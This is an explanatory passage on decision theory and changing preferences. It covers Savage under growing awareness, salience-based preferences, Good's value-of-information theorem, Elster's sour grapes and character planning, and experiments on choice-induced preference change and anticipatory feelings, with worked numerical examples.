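Decision theorists can deal with unforeseen possibilities while keeping most of Savage's theory. In *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, Dietrich (2018) considers a planner who is choosing a site for a nuclear power station and has never thought of a tsunami. In Dietrich's extension of the theory, an agent that becomes aware of new states or outcomes has to revise both its utilities and its probabilities. For outcomes it already had in mind, only the zero and unit of the utilities change, so the agent ranks them as before and the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same. The probabilities of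 events it already had in mind keep their ratios. Becoming aware of tsunamis could therefore change which site the planner prefers, but not whether the planner would rather have cheap electricity or an unspoiled coast.

### Preferences built from properties

Economists call a preference endogenous when something inside the situation they are modelling produces or changes it. Dietrich and List propose that a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options currently matter to that person, and they call these properties "motivationally salient". For example, after suffering from gallstones, a person may choose food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

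Their model combines a set of salient properties, M, which can change, with a fixed "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of properties. The person likes option x at least as much as option y when the salient properties of x rank at least as high as those of y.

Suppose someone is choosing between four cakes, and the only properties that can matter to them are being sweet and being healthy. Their weighing relation puts "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. This one ranking determines their preferences whatever they have in view:

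| Salient properties | Ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweet and healthy | Sweet healthy cake, then unsweetened healthy, then sweet unhealthy, then unsweetened unhealthy |
| Sweet only | The two sweet cakes tie for first, and the two unsweetened cakes tie for last |
| Healthy only | The two healthy cakes tie for first, and the two unhealthy cakes tie for last |
| Neither | All four cakes tie |

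If only sweetness is salient, the person prefers the sweet, unhealthy cake to the unsweetened, healthy one. Their preference reverses if health becomes salient too. They need not have learned anything, since they may have known all along which cakes were healthy.

Dietrich and List derive this structure from two conditions. First, a person is indifferent between options with the same salient properties. Second, a person's preference between two options stays the same when a property that neither option has becomes salient. If the properties shared by any two possible sets of salient properties can also be salient by themselves, then a person's preferences satisfy both conditions exactly when a single weighing relation can generate them all.

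The model can also explain how an institution might shape what people want. Dietrich and List mention Richard Titmuss's comparison of voluntary blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States. Titmuss suggested that payment can make people lose sight of the good they are doing.

In one numerical example, two players can each cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate, and both get 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. When only a player's own payoff is salient, defecting is better whatever the other does. If both payoffs are salient and the player ranks outcomes by their total, cooperating is better whatever the other does. It scores 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 3 rather than 2 against a defector. The player therefore cooperates, although the rules and the payoffs have not changed.

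A critic could object that the model is unfalsifiable, because an economist who sees someone choose the unhealthy cake can always say that health was not salient. Dietrich and List reply that the model makes predictions once it is combined with a hypothesis about what can be salient, what makes it salient, or how people weigh properties. For instance, if at most three properties can be salient, there are only 2³ = 8 combinations, so a person who ranked nine options without ties would refute the model. This test is weak because few experiments would produce such a ranking. A better test would be to establish independently what people are attending to and then predict their choices. In *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020) model a person who decides whether to treat an attribute, such as a job candidate's experience, as relevant when it becomes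 salient. They state conditions on the choice data alone that could show the model to be false.

The fixed weighing relation also limits which changes the model can describe. The cake eater can stop caring about sweetness, but can never come to prefer an unsweetened cake to an equally healthy sweet one. To describe someone who begins to find sweet things sickly, the model needs a new weighing relation, and it does not explain where that would come from. Dietrich and List acknowledge that one could also treat the weighing relation as a stable preference between options as the person perceives them. Tastes would then be fixed, but at a deeper level than in ordinary decision theory. This would support Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are stable, but not their explanation of why behaviour changes, because what someone notices can shift without any new information, price or skill.

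### How one change affects other desires

A bereaved person who no longer wants company will also lose interest in many things that involve it. Bradley's rule of generalised conditioning (2007, 2017) uses Jeffrey's framework to describe how a change in some attitudes should affect the rest.

First, divide the possibilities into cells A₁, A₂ and so on, chosen so that the experience directly changes only the person's attitudes to the cells. Let P and V be the old probabilities and desirabilities, and Q and W the new ones. For any other proposition B, the new probability is

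Q(B) = P(B given A₁) × Q(A₁) + P(B given A₂) × Q(A₂) + …

The rule for desires uses the difference that B makes within a cell, V(B and A₁) − V(A₁), which can be written D₁. The new desirability of B is

W(B) = Q(A₁ given B) × [W(A₁) + D₁] + Q(A₂ given B) × [W(A₂) + D₂] + …

The person keeps their old view of how much better or worse B makes each cell and combines it with their new attitude to the cell itself.

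Suppose the cells are "I spend the evening in company" and "I spend the evening alone". Before the letter, each has a probability of 1/2, and their desirabilities are 10 and −10. The person is thinking of going to a club, where they have a 0.8 chance of finding company. Company at the club is 2 points better than company in general, and being alone there is 3 points worse than being alone in general. Going to the club therefore has a desirability of 0.8 × (10 + 2) + 0.2 × (−10 − 3) = 7.

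After the letter, company has a desirability of −4 and being alone 4, while the probabilities are the same. The desirability of going to the club is now 0.8 × (−4 + 2) + 0.2 × (4 − 3) = −1.4. The person no longer wants to go, although they still think the club is better than most places for company.

Ordinary learning is a special case, in which one cell becomes certain. The general rule also lets desires change when no probability does, which standard theory rules out for fully described outcomes. But it takes the change from 10 to −4 as given, whatever its cause, so it describes how to be consistent after a change of taste without explaining why the change occurred or whether it was reasonable. It also gives the wrong answer if the cells are badly chosen. For example, if grief made the person dislike noisy places in particular, company at the club would no longer be 2 points better than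 company elsewhere, and the calculation would need more cells.

### Choosing a worldview

People sometimes try to change their own tastes, for instance by learning to enjoy a slower life. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues model people as adopting worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A person judges each possible worldview partly by the one they hold now and partly by the one they would then have. The relative weights depend on a trait that Bernheim and colleagues call mindset flexibility.

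In the version in their appendix, Bernheim and colleagues give the present worldview a weight of λ, a number between 0 and 1, and the new one a weight of 1 − λ. The person expects to act in whatever way the new worldview recommends, and chooses the worldview with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × (utility of that action by the new worldview) + λ × (utility of that action by the present worldview).

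As an invented example, suppose an ambitious lawyer values their long hours at 9. With a more relaxed outlook, the lawyer would work part-time and value that life at 12, but by present standards it is worth only 4. If λ is the weight given to present standards, changing outlook is worth 12(1 − λ) + 4λ = 12 − 8λ, while keeping the present outlook is worth 9. The lawyer should therefore change if λ is below 3/8. The appendix analyses a simple case with two actions and a continuous range of worldviews between two extremes, and in that case the best choice is always one of the extremes.

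This theory abandons the rule that a person evaluates everything by a single utility function. It also requires the 12 and the 9 to be on the same scale, although they belong to different worldviews. Expected utility theory cannot provide that scale, because the zero and unit of each utility function are arbitrary. Doubling every utility under the relaxed outlook would not change the choices the lawyer would make after adopting it, but it would give the lawyer much more reason to adopt it.

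### When free information makes things worse

Changes of taste also affect whether learning something is worthwhile. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Suppose option A is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, and option B is certain to be worth 4. Without more information, the agent should choose A, which has an expected utility of 5. If the agent can first find out what A is worth, it will choose A if the value is 10 and B if the value is 0. The expected utility is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

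The general proof starts with the act that is best by the agent's present beliefs. After any piece of news, the agent can still choose that act or switch to one that now looks better, so it does at least as well as it would by sticking to the original act. Its average expected utility over all possible news, weighted by probability, must therefore be at least as high as the original act's average, which equals that act's present expected utility.

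The theorem requires that the information be free and that the states not depend on what the agent does. Its proof also assumes that the agent will judge its options by the same utilities after the news as before. Suppose learning that A is worth 10 would destroy the agent's taste for A. The agent would then choose B whether the news was good or bad. By its current utilities, B is worth 4 either way, while choosing A without looking is worth 5. The agent can therefore rationally refuse the information, and would give up to 1 unit of utility to avoid it.

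The agent might be unsure whether good news would have this effect. If the probability of losing the taste after good news is q, getting the information is worth

0.5 × [(1 − q) × 10 + q × 4] + 0.5 × 4 = 7 − 3q.

This is more than 5 as long as q is less than 2/3, so a moderate risk that tastes will change does not justify staying ignorant.

The harm here comes from the agent having different tastes when it makes the later choice, not from the information itself. If it could commit in advance to taking A after good news, whatever it wanted by then, learning would again be worth 7 by its present standards. Dietrich and List's recovering alcoholic has a similar fear, that a different preference will take over inside the bar. Avoiding information for this reason is different from avoiding news because it would be painful to hear. The calculation assumes that the agent's present tastes are the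 right standard, which someone who trusted their future judgement more could dispute.

### Learning what one values

Reflection on one's own values can also change what one wants. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (November 2025), Alex John London and Aydin Mohseni prove a counterpart to Good's theorem for such reflection, which they model as dividing a coarse option into more specific ones that the agent had not considered.

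In the paper's main illustration, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange they have found. They see only two possibilities, sharing it or fighting over it, and neither is better than the other. After some thought, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Sharing the orange now divides into a good way and a bad way, and both prefer the good way to fighting.

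The same thing can happen to one person. Suppose someone values a night out at 5 and could go to either the opera or a football match. They expect that on reflection they would value one at 8 and the other at 2, but they don't yet know which is which. If they go out without thinking and are equally likely to end up at either, the average value is 5. If they think first, they can choose the one worth 8.

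London and Mohseni prove that, under certain assumptions, refining one of an agent's best options by dividing it into two more specific ones always has a positive expected value. The agent's present value for the option must equal the value it expects to give that option after reflection. The agent must be uncertain how the option will divide, with no chance that the two parts will be equal in value. Reflecting must not itself lower the agent's utility, and the decision to reflect must not be evidence about anything relevant. The agent must also be able to choose between the more specific options afterwards. If each round of reflection does lower utility by a fixed amount, and brings a smaller expected gain than the last, the agent should continue until the next expected gain would be less than that loss.

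London and Mohseni extend the result to some conflicts between people. Suppose two players are in a game where one's gain is the other's loss. If one of them refines an option, each player's payoff in the best equilibrium rises on average, provided the newly discovered differences in payoff are independent, so that one player's gain need not come from the other. They point out that the result would not apply to chess or poker, whose rules keep the players' interests opposed.

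The first assumption, which London and Mohseni call the refinement reflection principle, excludes many changes of taste. In the example of options A and B, A is now worth 5 on average. If good news would cut its value from 10 to 3, the agent should expect to value it later at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 rather than 5, which violates the principle. A person who expects a bereavement to spoil their enjoyment of company violates it too.

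The principle also permits some changes that are not learning. Suppose that, instead of reflecting, the person takes a pill that randomly makes them value either opera or football at 8 and the other at 2. The numbers are the same as before, so by the theorem's measure the pill raises the expected value from 5 to 8. But the person has discovered nothing about what they wanted before taking it. Reflection is a real improvement only if the later values better describe what the person already cared about. London and Mohseni have this kind of reflection in mind, since they describe refinement as making existing commitments more precise and distinguish it from experiences that transform people. The theorem does not prove that any particular piece of reflection meets this condition.

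### Do beliefs change tastes or only judgements?

*Try It, You'll Like It* (Lee, Frederick and Ariely, 2006) tested whether a belief can change an experience or only what people say about it afterwards. Pub customers compared ordinary beer with the same beer plus a few drops of balsamic vinegar. Some never learned about the vinegar, some learned about it before tasting, and others learned about it after tasting but before giving their opinion.

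About 60% of the people who never learned about the vinegar preferred the beer that contained it, compared with just over half of those who found out after tasting and about 30% of those who knew beforehand. If people had only counted vinegar as a mark against the beer, learning about it should have reduced their preference for that beer about as much after tasting as before. The large difference suggests that expecting vinegar made the beer taste worse.

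In *Marketing Actions Can Modulate Neural Representations of Experienced Pleasantness* (Plassmann et al., 2008), people in a brain scanner rated the same wine as more pleasant when they believed it was expensive. Activity also rose in a part of the brain associated with pleasure, but not in the areas that first process taste. When the participants later tasted the wines again without seeing prices, the difference in their ratings disappeared. Their belief about the price had affected how much they enjoyed the wine at the time, but had not given them a lasting taste for it.

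Neither experiment shows a change in fundamental preferences, because the participants presumably wanted a pleasant drink throughout. Stigler and Becker could treat the belief as one more input to enjoyment, as they did with advertising. But if beliefs help produce enjoyment, they are harder to separate from utilities. If the outcome in the decision table is "a glass of beer with vinegar", its utility depends on what the drinker believes. If the outcome is "a pleasant taste", its utility can stay fixed, but learning about the vinegar makes that outcome less likely. Good's theorem does not cover this case, because acquiring the information changes the taste, which is what the drinker cares about.

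Other experiments seem to show that people have no stable preferences that new beliefs could change. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes one in which students chose between two job offers. Job A paid $31,500 with 15 days of holiday, and Job B paid $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose Job B. When later asked what salary would make a job with 5 days of holiday exactly as good as Job A, most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred Job A to Job B. Kim concludes that people often construct their preferences when a question requires them, instead of consulting preferences they already have.

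Nobody gave the students new facts about the jobs between the two questions, but people can also learn from how a question is asked. Sher and co-authors (2022) argue that preferences may differ between contexts because people draw different inferences in each. To attribute different answers to a change of taste, an experimenter would have to make sure that people had the same information each time. Even then, Sher and co-authors add, different answers need not mean that either was a mistake, because a person may have no complete ranking of the options. A student who had never decided how much a day of holiday was worth could give both answers without having changed their mind.

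## What goes wrong when people want only what they think they can get?

Suppose the employer offering Job B tells the student that someone else has taken it. By the evening, the student thinks that nobody could live with five days of holiday a year and that Job A was always the better offer. The student has learned only that Job B is no longer available.

In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) called the result of such a change an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what the person believes is attainable. In the usual account of choice, circumstances determine a person's options, and the person chooses among them according to their preferences. Elster argued that circumstances can also shape the preferences. He asked whether society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have already shrunk to fit what society offers. Adaptive preferences are also a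 problem for the theory of individual choice.

In Elster's view, nobody decides to form an adaptive preference. Wanting something out of reach is unpleasant, and a blind psychological drive relieves the discomfort by weakening the want. Elster thought this process usually makes the unattainable option look worse rather than making the available ones look better. He also thought it tends to overshoot, so that people turn against the unattainable option more than they need to.

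### Four ways to walk away from the grapes

Elster opens the title chapter of *Sour Grapes* with La Fontaine's version of the fable, in which the fox says the grapes are too green and the poet asks whether this wasn't better than complaining. He also quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who thought the remark would be good Buddhism if it did not rest on an illusion about the grapes. In the preface to the book's 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton calls the fable a slightly inaccurate illustration, because the fox has a false belief, whereas an adaptive preference is a changed desire.

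At least four things could make a fox lose interest in grapes. One way to tell them apart is to imagine offering the fox a bunch it knows is sweet.

| What happens | What changes | What supports the change | What the fox does with the sweet bunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stops wanting grapes because it can't reach them | How much it wants to eat grapes | Nothing | Leaves it, unless the desire returns |
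| It decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour | Its belief about those grapes | Nothing | Eats it |
| It eats some grapes and finds that it dislikes them | Its belief about how much it enjoys grapes | The experience of eating them | Leaves it |
| It trains itself to want grapes less | How much it wants to eat grapes | Its aim of avoiding frustration | Leaves it, if the training worked |

Binmore's fox decides that the grapes are sour. Expected utility theory can describe this mistake without modification, because only the fox's probabilities have changed. The fox that tries grapes and dislikes them has made no mistake, because it has learned something relevant. Only the fox that stops wanting grapes and the fox that trains itself not to want them have changed what they want because of a belief about what they can get.

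Real cases are harder to classify. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, suggests that many of Elster's examples involve people who never stop wanting what they can't get, such as a lover or a promotion. They work up a dislike of it and dwell on its faults, but drop this attitude as soon as it becomes available. Breakey also describes people who have learned from repeated failure that nothing they do helps. They still have their desires but no longer act on them, so they appear to have lost them.

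### Counting a belief twice

An invented example shows what adaptation does to expected utility. Jumping for the grapes costs the fox 1 unit of utility in effort, and the fox believes it has a 0.2 chance of reaching them. If eating the grapes has a utility of 10, the attempt is worth

0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1,

so the fox should jump. But suppose the low chance of success has also spoiled the fox's appetite, so that eating the grapes has a utility of only 2. The attempt is then worth

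0.2 × 2 − 1 = −0.6,

and the fox walks away.

The calculation counts the fox's belief about reaching the grapes twice. The belief is already in the sum as the weight of 0.2, which makes an unlikely prize count for less than a certain one. It has also lowered the utility, which violates the independence of value. The utility would still be 10 if the fox had thought the grapes were easy to reach.

Suppose the utility of the grapes is always ten times the fox's believed chance p of getting them, so a chance of 0.2 gives a utility of 2. The attempt is then worth 10p² − 1, compared with 10p − 1 for a fox whose utility for the grapes stays at 10. The fox with the fixed utility jumps whenever p is above 0.1, but the adapting fox jumps only when p is above about 0.32. An observer who assumed that the grapes were worth 10 to the adapting fox would also misjudge its beliefs. At p = 0.2, the attempt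 is worth −0.6 to the adapting fox, but a believed chance of 0.04 would explain its behaviour just as well, since 0.04 × 10 − 1 is also −0.6.

Still, a fox that values the grapes at 2 is right to walk away by its present standards, and its preferences at that moment can satisfy all of Savage's postulates. Walking away is a mistake only if the correct value is 10, as it might be if the fox would enjoy eating the grapes as much as ever. In that case, the fox falsely believes that it would enjoy them less. If its enjoyment has faded along with its desire, it is less clear that the fox has made any mistake.

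If the fox has no chance of reaching the grapes, adaptation doesn't change its decision, because jumping is worth −1 whatever the grapes' utility. Adaptation does harm when success is unlikely but possible, or when circumstances improve and the fox's desire for the grapes does not recover. Suppose the fox could fetch a ladder, which would take 3 units of effort in total and raise its chance of success to 0.9. If the grapes have a utility of 10, using the ladder is worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6. If they have a utility of 2, it is worth 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2, so the fox doesn't use it.

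### How pessimism protects itself

A fox that never jumps cannot discover that it was wrong about its chances. Suppose the fox knows that the branch is either low, so that 60% of jumps succeed, or high, so that only 10% do. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to the branch being low, which makes its chance of success 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, as before. Suppose the branch is in fact low and has plenty of grapes.

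A fox that values a bunch at 10 will jump. If it succeeds, its probability that the branch is low rises to (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ 0.2 = 0.6, and its estimated chance for the next jump doubles to 0.4. If it fails, the estimate falls only to 0.15, and another jump is still worth 0.15 × 10 − 1 = 0.5. So the fox keeps jumping and will probably find out that the branch is low. A fox that values a bunch at 2 stays on the ground and keeps believing that its chance is 0.2 when it is actually 0.6.

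Pessimism alone can have this effect. A fox that valued the grapes at 10 but gave itself only a 0.05 chance would also stay on the ground. But a fox that loses its appetite will leave many more beliefs untested. Considering one jump at a time, a fox that values the grapes at 10 will jump, and so test its belief, if it thinks its chance is above 0.1, while a fox that values them at 2 will jump only if it thinks its chance is above 0.5. The second fox also has less to gain from learning the truth. If it knew that the branch was low, each jump would be worth only 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2 to it, compared with 5 for the first fox.

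The pessimist could discover its mistake without trying for the grapes, for example by seeing another fox reach them. The belief that the grapes are sour is harder to correct this way, because a fox that holds it could dismiss the other fox as having poor taste. It would have to eat a grape to be sure, and it sees no reason to make the effort.

### Training oneself to want less

Elster criticised desires that fit a person's circumstances, but he made an exception for character planning, in which people recognise their limits and deliberately cultivate desires they can satisfy, as the Stoics recommended. Breakey gives several reasons to do this. People who want what they cannot get suffer disappointment, worry about things they do not control, and may find the wanting itself unpleasant. Their hopeless projects also compete with their other aims.

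These costs can be added to the example. Suppose that wanting the grapes and not getting them feels bad enough to cost the fox 1.5 units. By its present standards, it has three options:

- jump, which is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.2
- stay on the ground and go on wanting the grapes, which is worth −1.5
- get rid of the desire and stay on the ground, which is worth 0

The fox therefore has a good reason to get rid of the desire, if it can do so without much effort. Its belief about its chances counts only once, as a weight in working out whether the desire is worth keeping. If the ladder were available, the same reasoning would support keeping the desire, because using the ladder would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1.5 − 3 = 5.85. A blind drive does not make this comparison, so it may remove a desire that was worth having. Planning also has a risk, because a fox that had lost its appetite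 might not want it back when someone brought a ladder.

It is hard to say exactly what distinguishes planning from adaptation. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) rejects several suggestions he finds in Elster's book. Elster describes adaptation as a "purely causal process", but planning has causes too. He says that adaptation happens behind the person's back, but so does becoming hungry or sleepy, which nobody regards as a threat to autonomy. He also says that drives shape adaptive preferences, while meta-preferences (preferences about what to prefer) shape planned ones. Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing has taught her to want to have only obedient desires. Without noticing, she suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. A meta-preference has shaped what she wants, but she has not planned anything.

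Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences have an explanation that must stay hidden from the person who holds them. The fox could hardly go on calling the grapes sour if it realised it did so only because they were out of reach. By contrast, someone who took up walking because they could not afford to sail can say so and still enjoy walking. Breakey thinks most cases fall between a hidden process and a deliberate programme. People tell themselves to get over a former lover, or burn the photographs, without following anything like a Stoic regimen.

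Colburn's test concerns how a person came to have a preference. In *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), Luc Bovens looks instead at the resulting preferences, and argues that they are coherent after character planning but not after sour grapes. As Colburn reads Bovens, someone with sour grapes changes their attitude to a particular thing without reconsidering their attitude to that kind of thing. The fox still likes ripe grapes in general and would eat an identical bunch from the next vine, but it has turned against this one. A character planner also revises the reasons behind the preference, for example by coming to care less about sweet food.

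This incoherence resembles a breach of Dietrich and List's condition that people should be indifferent between options with the same salient properties. The two bunches differ only in whether the fox can reach them, which is not a reason to enjoy one more than the other. But Colburn reports an objection from the philosopher David Zimmerman, who thinks Bovens overlooks important forms of adaptation by focusing on the content of preferences. A fox that blindly came to dislike all grapes and all other sweet food would have coherent preferences, but it would miss more good meals than a fox that had turned against a single bunch.

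### Comparing choices across situations

If an adapted preference can be coherent, an observer may have to compare what someone chooses in different circumstances to detect it. Hill's *Three analyses of sour grapes* compares three ways to model such preferences formally. Hill thinks logicians' theories of preference change have not given a clear understanding of adaptive preferences. In Hill's view, the underlying difficulty is relating the decisions a person makes in different situations, and a good model of sour grapes has to deal with several decisions and several situations at once.

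The fox poses a problem for Savage's method, which assumes that beliefs and utilities stay the same from one choice to the next. To find out whether the fox still wants grapes that are out of reach, an observer might lower the branch and watch. If the fox eats, it may have wanted the grapes all along, or lowering the branch may have revived its appetite and so changed the preference the observer was trying to measure.

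Offering the fox a bet with a small chance of winning grapes would not avoid the problem. If the fox's desire for grapes depends on its chance of getting them, the prize's utility changes with the odds, so the observer cannot use one bet to interpret another. As with the cook's ruined omelet, describing the prize more fully would only make a belief part of the outcome.

### Do people turn against what they give up?

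According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster sees adaptation as an unconscious reaction to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes conflict with each other or with what they do. The psychologist Jack Brehm published an early test of dissonance theory in 1956. He asked 225 women students to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two as a gift, and then had them rate the appliances again. After choosing between two appliances they had liked about equally, the students tended to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower.

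Psychologists call this widening gap the spreading of alternatives, and have commonly interpreted it as a way of reducing dissonance (Lee and Holyoak, 2023). On this view, the good points of the rejected appliance are uncomfortable to think about, so the chooser comes to like it less. Another explanation, self-perception theory, is that people learn what they like by observing their own choices. If so, the choice changes a person's beliefs about their preferences but need not change the preferences themselves.

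Psychologists overlooked a third possibility for about fifty years. In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that Brehm's design can produce spreading even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose someone's true liking is 6 out of 10 for poster A and 8 for poster B, but because ratings are imprecise, they rate both 7. When they choose between the two, they will probably take B. When they rate the posters again, the new ratings are likely to be closer to 6 and 8. It looks as if choosing B made them like B more and A less, but the choice only revealed a difference that the first ratings missed.

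The same reasoning applies to an experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third. Only 37% chose the rejected sticker, compared with 53% of children who had not made the first choice. Stable preferences could explain this result, although it looks like evidence that rejecting a sticker makes children like it less. If A, B and C are the stickers, there are six possible orders of preference. A child who picks A over B probably has the order ABC, ACB or CAB, and only the first ranks B above C. With stable preferences, about a third of the children should therefore choose B, which is close to the 37% who did.

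Chen and Risen tested their argument on 80 students, who ranked fifteen art prints twice. Between the two rankings, half the students chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth. The other half made that choice after the second ranking. From the first ranking to the second, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places among students who chose between rankings and 1.75 places among those who chose afterwards, whose choice came too late to have caused the change. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

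In this study, each chosen print had only a small chance of becoming the student's prize, so there may have been little dissonance to reduce. Chen and Risen therefore ran a second study with 100 students, who were told they would definitely receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places when the choice came first and 0.94 when it came last. That difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

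Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the design always exaggerates spreading. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is false in general, because people with fixed preferences can also produce no spreading or even negative spreading. If two items start with different ratings, part of the gap may be due to chance and will tend to shrink when people rate the items again, which can offset the bias that Chen and Risen identified. The theorem holds when the initial ratings are equal. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the design is flawed, but think the older experiments still provide some evidence because they consistently found positive spreading.

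### What remains after the correction

One way to remove the bias is to stop the choice from revealing anything about preferences. Sharot (2010) asked people to choose between two holiday destinations that supposedly flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second. The screen showed only meaningless strings of letters, so the choices could not reflect what people liked. Participants still gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen. Their ratings did not change when a computer made the choice for them. Johansson (2013) used choice blindness, in which experimenters mislead people about which option they chose, and also found that choices affect later preferences.

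The effect is smaller in studies that correct for the bias than in the earlier ones. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, combined four corrected studies and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of the traditional experiments. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49), with no sign that publication bias had inflated it.

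This is good evidence that choosing something can change how people rate it. It is less clear how long the change lasts or how widely it occurs. One study retested people after three years, but Izuma and Murayama point out that it did not report a significant difference from the control condition then. *Does Choice Change Preferences? (2021)* describes a large preregistered online experiment on choices under risk, in which participants' decisions affected their pay. The experiment found no support for the idea that merely choosing changes preferences. This result matters more to decision theorists than another experiment with posters would, because expected utility theory is mainly about choices under risk.

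### Giving something up and being unable to get it

The people in Brehm's experiment gave up an appliance they could have had, while the fox never had the option of eating the grapes. This difference matters if people change their ratings because they need to justify their own decisions, since the fox has no decision to justify. Sharot found that people's ratings did not change when a computer chose for them, which suggests that personal choice matters. But the holidays were hypothetical, so the computer did not put any destination out of reach.

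Free-choice experiments also provide little evidence about how probability affects preferences. Participants know they will not get the item they rejected, and experimenters don't vary how likely they were to get it. Participants also receive something they like about as much, whereas the fox goes hungry. The experiments show that preferences can shift in response to a person's situation, but not that people want something less because they think they are unlikely to get it.

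Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, came closer to testing this. Before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave 288 people different information about whether George W. Bush or Al Gore was likely to win. Supporters of both parties tended to find a candidate more desirable when his victory seemed more likely, even if they opposed him. In a second study, 203 students rated possible changes in tuition fees that had a low, medium or high chance of happening. They also rated more likely changes as more desirable when the change was large enough to matter to them.

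These participants had not chosen the outcome, so they had no decision to justify. But their beliefs about the candidates may have changed instead of their tastes. A candidate who is likely to win presumably has many supporters, and voters might take this as a sign that he would be a better president than they had thought. Kay and colleagues found the effect only among people who cared about the result. This counts against the explanation, since the others could have drawn the same inference.

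An experiment with a visible lottery would be a cleaner test. If people knew that a random draw had set their chance of winning a prize at 5% or 50%, they could infer nothing from the odds about how good the prize was. Any difference in how much the two groups wanted it would be evidence that the probability had affected the utility. Afterwards, the experimenter could offer everyone the prize at the same price to see whether the people with poor odds had really lost interest or had only said so.

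## What if people care about their own beliefs?

Someone who knows they have a 50% chance of winning a lottery will probably enjoy the wait for the draw more than someone who knows they have a 5% chance, because they have more reason to look forward to winning. That pleasure comes from what they believe about their chances, and they have it before the draw, even if they go on to lose. Economists call a preference belief-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on what someone believes. The cook who minded a ruined omelet more after feeling sure the egg was good had a belief-dependent preference.

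Bereavement and sour grapes changed what people wanted, but here the wants can stay the same because a belief is itself something a person wants to have or avoid. Standard theory excludes this because it treats beliefs only as a guide to action. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, trace the alternative to a 1982 model by George Akerlof and William Dickens. In that model, workers take jobs in a dangerous industry knowing that they will later talk themselves out of their fear, and may then not use safety equipment.

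### A test that changes nothing

A patient has a probability of 1/2 of being healthy and can take a test that settles the matter. No treatment exists, so the result cannot change anything the patient does. Let p be the patient's probability of being healthy after whatever they have learned. Certainty of health feels like 1 and certainty of illness like 0, but patients differ in how they feel in between:

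| Feeling at probability p | Value of not knowing | Value of taking the test | What the patient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| √p | 0.71 | 0.5 | Avoids the test |
| p | 0.5 | 0.5 | Doesn't mind either way |
| p² | 0.25 | 0.5 | Takes the test |

The test is worth 0.5 to all three patients, because it leads to a feeling of 1 or 0 with equal probability. They differ in how they feel while uncertain. An even chance of being healthy gives the first patient 71% of the comfort of certain health, which the test would put at risk. It gives the third patient only a quarter of that comfort, so this patient has little to lose by taking the test.

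Ordinary expected utility allows only the middle row. If health has a utility of 1 and illness 0, an even chance of health must be worth 0.5. No fixed utilities for "healthy" and "ill" produce 0.71. The independence of value fails here because how much health contributes depends on how likely the patient thinks it is.

One repair is to treat the patient's final belief as the outcome. The table does this by averaging the patient's feelings over the beliefs they might end up with. Expected utility then works as before, but the consequences now include a belief, which they never do in Savage's framework. Eliaz and Spiegler compare the result to gambling. The patient's current probability is like wealth, and a test is like a fair bet because it may raise or lower that probability but leaves it unchanged on average. A patient whose feelings follow a curve that flattens out, like √p, avoids such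 bets, while one whose curve steepens, like p², seeks them.

Free information never lowers expected utility under Good's theorem, but taking the test lowers the first patient's expected utility by about 0.21. If a treatment existed, this patient would take the test only if being able to act on the result was worth more than 0.21 on average.

Many people refuse useful results. Eliaz and Spiegler cite a 1998 study by Lerman and colleagues in which 46% of people who had given blood for genetic testing declined to learn whether they were susceptible to breast cancer. The refusal rate doesn't show why they declined. Some may have dreaded the news, while others may have worried that an insurer would find out. Li (2020), in *Preferences for partial information and ambiguity*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on feelings about beliefs. People who dislike not knowing the odds can be averse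 to partial information for that reason alone.

### Who chooses the belief?

The patient in the table chooses whether to take a test, but does not choose what to believe afterwards. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy's 2001 theory of anticipatory feelings works the same way. Their agent lives for two periods. Its utility in the first period depends on what happens then and on the probabilities it assigns to what will happen in the second. The agent updates by Bayes's rule, and can influence its feelings only through what it does and what it finds out. In a later paper, Caplin and Leahy considered a doctor deciding whether to reveal a patient's condition. Some patients want their beliefs to stay close to where they started, and others want the opposite. Reporting only good news would do little to protect the first group, because a patient who understood the policy would take silence as bad news.

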